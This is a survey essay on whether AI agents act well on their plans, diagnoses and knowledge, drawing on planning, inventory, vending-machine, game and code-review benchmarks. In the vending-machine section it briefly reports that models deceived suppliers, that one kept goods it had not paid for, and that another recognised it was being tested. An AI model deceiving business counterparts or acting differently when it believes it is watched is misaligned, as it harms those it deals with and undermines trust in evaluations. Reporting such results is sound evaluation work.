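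Even when a plan is enforced, the agent may reach its limit on actions before finishing it. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench averaged almost 14 steps, of which the agent completed two. It finished the whole plan for 0.5 percent of the bugs, yet it fixed 44 percent of them in this mode. Most of the plans for the bugs it fixed must have contained steps that the repair did not need.

A good-looking plan doesn't predict success either. Another model graded plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agent did with them. DeepSeek's text plans for ALFWorld averaged 2.84, and the agent succeeded with them about half the time. Its search plans averaged 2.53, but the agent succeeded with them nine times out of ten. Within each mode, a plan's grade had almost no relation to whether the agent solved the task. Since most of the plans got high grades, small differences between them may not mean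 much. Still, a user who finds such a plan sensible has learned very little about whether the agent will succeed.

### When leaving the plan is right

An agent should depart from its plan when it learns that the plan is wrong or that a step is unnecessary. In another ALFWorld task, the plan listed two ways to find a tomato, one starting at the fridge and one at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop. It had no need to complete every step of both routes. Oota and colleagues say this is why results for search plans can't be compared with the other results.

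Sequential plans raise the same problem. The agent may revise the remaining steps in this mode, but the program compares its actions with the original list. DeepSeek chose this mode for most ALFWorld tasks, so some of the plans counted as broken may be sensible revisions. The published rates do not separate these from plans in which the agent dropped steps.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of programming agents, offers better evidence on when departing from a plan helps. It examined 21,120 attempts by four models to fix bugs in the same harness, SWE-agent. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch. The researchers also ran the task without a plan and with six altered versions of that plan.

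They score each attempt on three measures: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and how far the agent avoids phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits at once skips two of the four planned phases. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the three measures, so its overall score is ∛0.25, or about 0.63.

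For two of the four models, attempts that fixed the bug followed the plan significantly more closely than those that failed. GPT-5 mini showed no such pattern. It often skipped the reproducing test when a bug was easy and followed the plan more closely when a bug was hard, as a competent programmer might. It also lost points for running the project's existing tests, a useful step that the plan did not mention.

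Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but each also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Chance explains many of these. After repeated runs, only 4 to 16 bugs per model consistently required removing the plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues read, the model followed the plan and wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the code correctly. Because the bugs are public, the model may also have seen the solution in its training data, so success without a test is not always a sign of good judgement.

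Following a bad plan can be worse than having none. When the researchers removed only the step of writing a test that reproduces the bug, GPT-5 mini and the coding model Devstral-small wrote such tests less often than they did with no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs. DeepSeek-R1's results fell much further, but largely because it began to write commands in the wrong format. Agents did not follow every bad instruction, however. When the plan put the test after the patch, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway.

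The harness can also counter forgetting by reminding the agent of the plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised all four models' success rates and kept them from drifting into irrelevant parts of the code. Unlike enforcement, a reminder leaves the agent free to depart from the plan, so it suits work where the plan may turn out to be wrong.

Models are also poor at choosing a planning mode. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 72 percent of tasks when it picked the mode, but would have solved 92 percent by always using search. To test whether it matched modes to tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled its choices among the tasks, so that it used each mode as often as before but on random tasks. With the shuffled choices, it would have solved 74.5 percent. In none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark they tested did the model's own choices do reliably better than shuffled ones.

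Matching modes to tasks may not help much, though. Running search three times on each ALFWorld task solved 98 percent of the tasks, while running each of the four modes once solved 95 percent. DeepSeek's main mistake was choosing a weaker mode too often. Reasoning before the choice lowered its success rate to 66 percent, and a few examples of tasks paired with the modes that had solved them brought it back up to 81 percent.

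### Naming a problem and acting on it

Unlike a plan, a diagnosis doesn't specify what to do, so the agent has to work out each week what the diagnosis implies. *STOCKTAKE*, a stock-ordering test by Deb and Krishnan, shows that models with nearly equal diagnoses can get very different results.

The model orders stock for an importer that sells about 20 units a week, and six things can go wrong that it can't observe directly: demand can shift, the supplier can fail, freight prices can jump, the port can become congested, quality can slip and the Suez Canal can close. The weekly report contains only symptoms, and some of them are misleading. Ship counts drop just as they would in a false alarm during the first week of a real canal closure, and the supplier's grade on its scorecard is always one too high.

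After reading the report, the model may take precautions, such as fixing the freight price for several weeks or having a delivery inspected. It then places an order, which can be for zero units, and must write a rationale before the simulation moves to the next week. Each run therefore produces 26 rationales. A second model reads each one separately and lists which of the six problems the first model described as current.

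Timing matters because of the costs. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Shipping it by air costs $15 and it arrives the next week, but only 20 units a week can go by air. Each unit in stock or on the way costs $1 a week, and each unit the importer cannot deliver to a customer costs $20.

Deb and Krishnan compare the model's total cost with those of two programs. The first follows a simple rule that ignores the symptoms. Each week it orders enough that the stock on hand plus the stock on the way totals about 93 units, which covers four weeks of normal demand plus a safety margin. The second is the reference program, which gets the same reports as the model. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, tests a short list of orders and precautions in each, and picks the option with the lowest average cost.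 The hidden events are fixed in advance for each of the 50 scenarios and do not depend on what is ordered, so the model and both programs face the same events.

This design allows separate measurements of knowing and acting. The rationales show whether the model noticed a problem, and the costs show what it made of the information. The skill score puts the simple rule at 0 and the reference program at 1:

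skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

In the first scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169 = 0.26, meaning it saved about a quarter of what using the symptoms well could have saved.

Here are the results for all the scenarios:

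| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Median skill | Cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, and the two with the lowest skill were slightly faster than the others. Both did worse on average than the simple rule. DeepSeek, one of the two, beat the rule in more than half of the scenarios, but a minority of very expensive runs pulled its average below zero. Each model played each scenario only once, so chance may have strongly affected the result for any single scenario. The difference between the top two models and the bottom two is too large and consistent for chance to explain much of it.

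The shortfall may not be entirely a failure to act. A manager who knows the port is congested must still estimate how long the congestion will last to choose the right order, and the reference program has the advantage of exact probabilities for this. A low score may therefore reflect poor forecasts as well as poor decisions. The comparison with the simple rule does not have this weakness, because the rule makes no forecasts about the hidden problems. Any of the models could have roughly matched the rule by ignoring the symptoms.

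Deb and Krishnan also counted how often the importer ran out of stock in weeks when the model had correctly named a problem. This happened in 24 to 34 percent of such weeks, and in 34 to 43 percent in the scenarios with long-lasting trouble. For every model, stock ran out less often in troubled weeks that the model had failed to diagnose. Claude's rate was 19 percent in those weeks, compared with 34 percent in the weeks it diagnosed correctly. This is probably because the weeks bad enough to notice are also the hardest to get through, not because noticing a problem causes shortages. A shortage may also result from an order placed three weeks earlier, before there was anything to notice.

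### Doing too little and doing too much

Claude's run in the first scenario is an example of doing too little. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, while demand rose. Claude noticed the first signs in week 16 and skipped its sea order, hoping that conditions would improve. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it wrote that 104 units were on the way and that more would only add to "an already oversized pipeline". Those units were stuck behind the congestion Claude had diagnosed. The importer ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference program had kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

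The striking remark in week 22 probably wasn't the most expensive mistake, because a sea order placed that week could not have arrived before week 25. To keep the shelves stocked until then, Claude would have had to order more by sea earlier or fly units in at $15 each, less than the $20 penalty for a missed sale.

DeepSeek overreacted in a scenario where the canal closed for only two weeks. It correctly identified the closure in week 4. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight price for a month, flown in extra units and ordered 80 more, although 117 were already on the way and only about 20 were selling each week. In week 6 it correctly reported that the canal was reopening, but by then it had committed the money. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

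These two runs don't represent how the two models behaved overall. In all nine scenarios where Claude did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the entire cost gap between it and the rule, mostly in response to real disruptions. Its worst results therefore came from overreacting. GPT-5.4, which had the best average, tended to do too little. In 87 percent of the scenarios where freight prices spiked, it never locked in a price, even though it mentioned the spikes in its rationales. For DeepSeek and Grok, the evidence of overreaction comes from reading individual runs, because Deb and Krishnan did not break down those models' costs.

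Instructing the models to act on every diagnosis would therefore help in some cases and make others worse. The models often misjudged how large a response to make, and a correct diagnosis does not determine that.

### Running a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and less controlled test of the same kind. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. GPT-6 Astra has the highest published average, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $9,235 for Opus 5.5, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as Astra.

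Unlike *STOCKTAKE*, this test has no reference program with the same information as the model, so a low balance does not show whether the model misread its situation or responded badly. A high balance isn't purely a sign of good management either, because all three of the new models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

One result suggests that knowledge of the task can fail to help. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2, which came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine. The model had recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected, correctly, that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, and it placed orders too small to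 earn wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

In the first phase of an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow procedures. It had previously promised customers a low price and quick delivery straight away, but now it had to look up the price and delivery time before answering.

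A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It told the shopkeeper to "execute with discipline" and demanded profit margins of at least 50 percent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. The procedures could help more than the chief executive because they changed what the shopkeeper had to do before it made an offer, while the chief executive mostly added more good advice.

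The latest real-world trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave models much more freedom by having them think up businesses and run them for real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Few human founders would show a profit after three days either, and over such a short period the ranking mostly favored the model that spent the least.

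## Games: knowing the rules and strategy, and playing well

Games let testers judge an agent's decisions within hours, rather than the months it may take in a business. The rules are fixed, so testers can ask a model about them separately from having it play, and the software that runs the game keeps score. Many games generate a new map each time, so a model can't repeat a solution it saw in training. It has to recall a general fact, such as that old meat can be poisonous, and notice that it applies to the meat it is about to eat.

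### Six games and five questions

Paglieri and colleagues built *BALROG* from six games, ranging from ones that people master in seconds to NetHack, which takes years. In BabyAI, the player follows short instructions in a grid. TextWorld consists of text adventures, and Crafter is a survival game about gathering materials and making tools. In Baba Is AI, the player solves puzzles by pushing words around to change the rules. MiniHack consists of short tasks built with NetHack's software.

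In the original tests of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average across the six games, 33 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best NetHack score, only 1.57 percent. To score NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to work out how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the two percentages for the levels it reached, not the share of the game it completed. This probably overstates the progress of agents that rush down the stairs, because most people who get deep into the dungeon have built up their strength on the way.

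Seven models answered the NetHack questionnaire about five beginners' mistakes, and the relevant situation came up in play for 24 of the 35 combinations of model and question. If partly correct conclusions count as correct, the researchers' grades add up as follows:

| | Avoided the mistake | Made the mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded that players should avoid it | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Did not conclude this | 1 | 6 | 7 |

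Models that had reached the right conclusion avoided the mistake about half the time, compared with one time in seven for the others. The right conclusion may have helped, but with so few cases the difference could also be chance. In the clearest failure, all seven models concluded that players should avoid rotten food, but five of them ate it. Three models were right about the stairs on the first level, but two of them still left the dungeon. Some models also died from overeating, although their instructions advised against it.

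Agents also played poorly because they wandered back into rooms they had already explored and let monsters corner them. The questionnaire did not cover these skills. A model that avoided all five mistakes would still have been far from winning.

Examples of good play did not reliably help either. In *LMAct* (2024), Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues gave models up to 512 complete demonstrations by an expert in tasks that included chess and tic-tac-toe. The models rarely matched the expert, and adding more demonstrations often made little difference.

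### NetHack two years later

NetHack scores rose slowly at first. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists averages from the *BALROG* leaderboard of 1.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.8 percent, but its standard error was 3.2 points, so one or two lucky games may explain its lead. Models improved more on MiniHack's shorter tasks, where the best score rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

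GPT-6 Astra has since scored 20.6 percent in one game, which *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports as the best score on the leaderboard. This is the best of five games, so it is not comparable with the averages above. It is still a large advance on 2024, when the best single game ended on the third level of the dungeon.

Some of the failures in NetHack come from losing track of information during the game. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, files for its notes. Claude Opus 4.6 then read complete records of its games and revised the agent's instructions, code and file formats. After one map file filled up with thousands of duplicate coordinates, Claude introduced a format that removed them. The revisions raised Qwen's average from 0.4 to 1.6 percent in NetHack and from 7.5 to 27.5 percent in MiniHack. The model that chose the moves stayed the same, but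 a much stronger model had written its new instructions, which may have improved its strategy as well as its notes.

Fox and colleagues tested an agent that can run programs and search a log of its play. The harness adds every observation and action to the log, which the agent keeps across five consecutive games of NetHack. GPT-5.6's best game out of five averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. Luck alone would make the best of five games score higher than the first, but both versions had this advantage. In the first game, before the log contained anything from earlier games, the difference was small.

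All five games started from the same seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. The agent may therefore have learned from the log what lay ahead in this dungeon, as well as how to play better.

### A game that models have not read about

Models' training data includes a great deal about NetHack. The research group Epoch AI wanted a game that models would have to learn, so it chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives by playing cards. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced player two to four hours.

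Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the five days either 10 or 30 times. They were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, and were encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. Yet their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the human reference of 20 objectives, set by one experienced player. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

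The models' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, the game's form of damage. The player has a deck of 24 cards, fatigue removes cards from it, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck is the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. An expert uses few resources to deal with dangerous creatures and obstacles before pursuing an objective, but the models often went straight for the objective and took the fatigue.

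| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The numbers of rounds fit the formula 24 / (1 + fatigue), which implies that the deck loses one card per round in addition to fatigue. Under this formula, the same reduction in fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. So although the two models were about halfway between random play and the expert in fatigue, they were only a quarter of the way in rounds, which a player needs to complete objectives.

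The models also made poor use of their practice. Players choose their deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, each combining a background, a specialty and a role (4 × 4 × 2). Each model used its most-used type in 50 to 100 percent of its practice playthroughs. The older models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemma similarly neglected untried buttons in the bandit games, but there every press counted towards the total, while here practice didn't count towards the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended four practice playthroughs as quickly as it could to get to the scored ones.

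To find out how much of the problem was missing strategy, Epoch AI gave the models a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The models had the guide in front of them while they played, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21, depending on the model, and most of the gap between them and the expert remained. They did not have to explain the advice in their own words, so they may have misunderstood some of it.

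### From July to October

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes several changes made to the test since then. Epoch AI first replaced its single human reference with a group of players. In July and August 2026, it paid 15 people $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to play under conditions close to those of the models, with the same information and up to ten playthroughs. Two of them dropped out early. The players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and their experience with the game varied. Their median score is therefore a rough standard and a poor guide to how an average person would do.

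With the release of GPT-6 Astra, the average performance of the best models passed that median, and they occasionally played as well as the top human. Part of Astra's improvement came from working out that one card lets the player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without realizing this, but the best of the human players had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Astra's published score comes from games without the card. The human players could use it, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to Astra.

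The results on practice also changed. Epoch AI now measures what a model gains from practice by comparing two separate runs. In one, the model plays ten times and only the last two playthroughs count. In the other, it plays twice and both count. Each run's result is the better of its two scored playthroughs, so luck helps both equally. In July, the gain from practice was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

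The test may have caused part of the earlier failure. Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version. The auditors praised the game but wrote that, as a test of learning, the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning it did not bring out what the models could do. A model could carry lessons forward only in its notes and through compaction, in which a summary replaces older text once the input gets too long. The auditors found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly.

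Epoch AI rejected that suggestion because it considers note-taking part of the skill it wants to measure. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the purpose of the test. A company that plans to use a model with no special preparation needs to know whether the model keeps good notes unprompted, while someone who wants to know whether it can learn at all should give it the best notebook available. Epoch AI agrees that its test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

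In its own experiments, compacting at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's maximum raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These differences amount to about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, roughly what the first strategy guide had added. But the July tests used the lower threshold, which suited both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the threshold doesn't explain why those two models failed to improve.

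### How much the harness contributes

The clearest figures on the harness come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. If a typical person completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 0.25.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

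| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the second harness, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In the standard harness, it looked much weaker, and its score depended heavily on reasoning effort. Between requests, it lost whatever it had left out of its notes and had to work it out again. This loss of earlier reasoning was much of the problem, though the standard results alone could suggest that Astra was bad at applying the rules it had discovered.

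An agent must also be able to find the information it has stored. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 24 percent as an ordinary coding agent and 41 percent with their searchable log. When it had the log but could only read files, it scored 23 percent. Adding text search raised the score to 27 percent, and letting the agent analyse the log with Python programs raised it to 38 percent. The benefit varied by game. In one where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the log raised the score from 34 to 100 percent. In games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, the agent did well without the log.

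The harness also matters in Baba Is You, the game that inspired the Baba Is AI puzzles in *BALROG*. In 2024, the best model solved 44 percent of those puzzles. In August 2026, Migdał tested models on levels from the original game in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 14 of the 15 levels in the second stage, with one attempt per level. Migdał looked for signs that the models had memorised the solutions and found none.

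DeepSeek's models did much worse in the company's own harness than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Grok did slightly worse in its maker's harness than in a neutral one. Models also differed in how they balanced thinking and trying things out. The small model Qwen3.8 27B tried to work out whole solutions at once without exploring the board, and succeeded in only 21 percent of its attempts at the first stage. Gemini 3.6 Flash acted a great deal but thought too little. Its first-stage attempts cost $124 in total, while its successor solved every level on every attempt for about $5.

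Language models have also needed less help to play Pokémon over time. qingze's *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, an early milestone in the game. Its harness gave it a navigation tool and text taken from the game's memory. For the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic presented a run in which the model finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only what it could see on the screen. Both the model and the harness changed between these runs, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. But Fable 5's success is stronger evidence of the model's own ability, because its harness gave it less help.

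### General advice and specific instructions

Epoch AI later rewrote its guide to Earthborne Rangers. The new version recommended a particular deck and listed explicit steps for scoring high, and it helped the models more than the first guide did. The scoring rule and other settings changed at the same time, so the new guide may not account for all of the improvement.

Still, there is good reason to expect specific instructions to work better, because a list of steps settles many decisions the player would otherwise have to make. "Deal with threats before pursuing objectives" is sound advice, but in every round the player still has to see which creature is a threat, which card would stop it and whether the card is worth using. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble applying maxims. In Anthropic's shop, too, a required price check helped more than a chief executive's calls for discipline.

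But steps written in advance work only when the situation repeats. They suit Earthborne Rangers because every playthrough covers the same five days. Nobody can write such steps for a NetHack dungeon that the game hasn't generated yet, so a NetHack player needs the general skill. Epoch AI itself calls the new guide an "answer sheet". A high score with such detailed steps is also weaker evidence of general skill, because the guide's author has already made many of the difficult choices.

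Software can apply some rules whenever their conditions are met. These rules are more specific than general advice but fall short of a full list of steps. For example, a harness could block the upward stairs on the first level of NetHack, so the model would not have to remember to avoid them. Similarly, pressing every button once removed Gemma's main mistake in the bandit games. This approach works for mistakes that people can foresee and software can detect. Rotten food would be harder, because the harness would have to judge whether an item had gone bad.

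### How far the results carry

A model that leads in one game doesn't always lead in another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 39 models by their results in a range of games. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with an Elo rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra, despite its records in NetHack and ARC-AGI-3, is fourth with 313. On the usual Elo scale, Carbon should score about 65 percent against Astra. Fable 5.2, third in this ranking, came 12th in the test of running a vending machine.

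Training may explain some of the differences. In July, Epoch AI suggested that focused training could probably improve play in games like Earthborne Rangers, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. If a company later trains a model on many similar games, the model's game scores may rise faster than its ability to learn an unfamiliar job.

Most work also lacks the features that make games good tests. ARC Prize points out that its own games have predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. An employee can rarely redo the same week, and may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. Good results in games are therefore most informative about work with clear goals, quick feedback and room to try again. Failures in games are a more limited guide. For example, how often models ate rotten food in 2024 is weak evidence of how often a current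 model would make the same kind of mistake at work.

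## Programming: from a correct description to software that works

An agent can run the software it writes, so it gets quicker and more exact feedback than in most kinds of work. A program's tests work much like the score in a game, but they check only what someone thought to test.

A programming task has roughly six parts, and a good account of any of them can hide a failure:

| Part | A convincing account | What may still be wrong |
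|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The agent restates it correctly. | The program leaves out a requirement that the user's examples don't show. |
| Find the relevant code | The agent names the right file. | Other code depends on that file and breaks. |
| Write the change | The code is tidy and well commented. | It crashes, or nothing ever calls it. |
| Run it | The agent explains what the program will do. | The program does something else. |
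| Judge the result | All the tests pass. | They would also pass on broken code. |
| Repair it | The agent explains the bug. | The bug is still there. |

Running the program immediately exposes a crash or a wrong prediction. But a missing requirement or a weak test can go unnoticed however many times the program runs, because nothing in those runs contradicts the agent's account.

### Predicting what a program will do

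A model can write working code without tracing what each line does to particular data. CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, used 800 short Python functions to test this tracing ability. The model had to predict a function's output from a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a programmer at undergraduate level could run each function mentally.

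Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built a harder test from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. One of them reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps two counts, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. When it reads a 0, the new counts are 1 and *a* + *b*. When it reads a 1, they are *b* and *a* + 1. After each character, it adds the new *b* to a total. For the input 00110, it runs like this:

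| Character | *a* | *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. In the long version, the input is "01" repeated 501 times, and the program prints 251,502. Models had to predict the output of both runs, as well as the values of certain variables midway through the long run and just after its main loop. They could not run any code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned at length:

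| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables midway | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted only 46 percent of the short outputs and 33 percent of the long ones.

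Scores on long runs are lower partly because there are more steps, but the long inputs also produce bigger numbers and may make the program take different branches. A model can sometimes skip the steps. In the example, every 1 adds 2 to the total and the zeros add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, so a model that spots the pattern needs only a short sum. The questions about variables are harder partly because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

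The test shows that even a strong model can misjudge what a given program will do. It doesn't show directly how often a model mispredicts code it has just written, because the models didn't write these programs.

Predicting output and repairing software also seem to be partly separate skills. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running programs. Its CRUXEval score for predicting outputs rose from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 18 percent. An agent that can run code has little need to predict the result. Prediction matters more when a user asks what a program would do instead of running it, perhaps because the program deletes files or sends payments.

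### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge the changes that contributors propose. METR (2025) compared automated tests with human review of whether changes were ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38 percent of runs. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none of the attempts ready to merge.

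Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had done much of the job, but a user who merged its code because it passed the tests would not have known that it still needed this work.

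One task was to write a function that extracts part of a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one. If the requested part runs past the end of the string, the maintainers' version explicitly moves the end point back to the last character. Claude's version instead looks up a position that doesn't exist and gets an undefined value, which JavaScript happens to treat as the end of the string. The output is right, but a programmer who later changes that code could easily break it.

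METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better judges. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. Five models wrote the pull requests, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

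The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68 percent. METR treats this as a measure of how much maintainers' judgements vary, and divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. On average, the approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that about 58 percent of attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

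On these averages, about four in ten of the changes that passed would still not have been good enough to merge. METR describes the share as roughly half. With only 47 human-written changes, the 68 percent could plausibly be between 55 and 81 percent, which would put the share of passing changes not good enough to merge between about 30 and 50 percent.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review just slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. The quality of GPT-5's code was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

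METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from 2025. It also found signs that test scores were rising faster than approval rates, but these largely disappeared when it counted only the leading models of each period.

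Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a repeatable test. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 maintainers defined in advance what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each change gets a score on a weighted list of criteria, or zero if it fails any essential one.

### Fitted to the examples, or unable to run

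Users of coding agents often can't write a test suite, so they describe what they want and give an example or two. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this situation with 25 tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent. In ten tasks it has to build a new agent, in ten it has to add features to an existing one, and in five it has to raise the score of an agent that already works.

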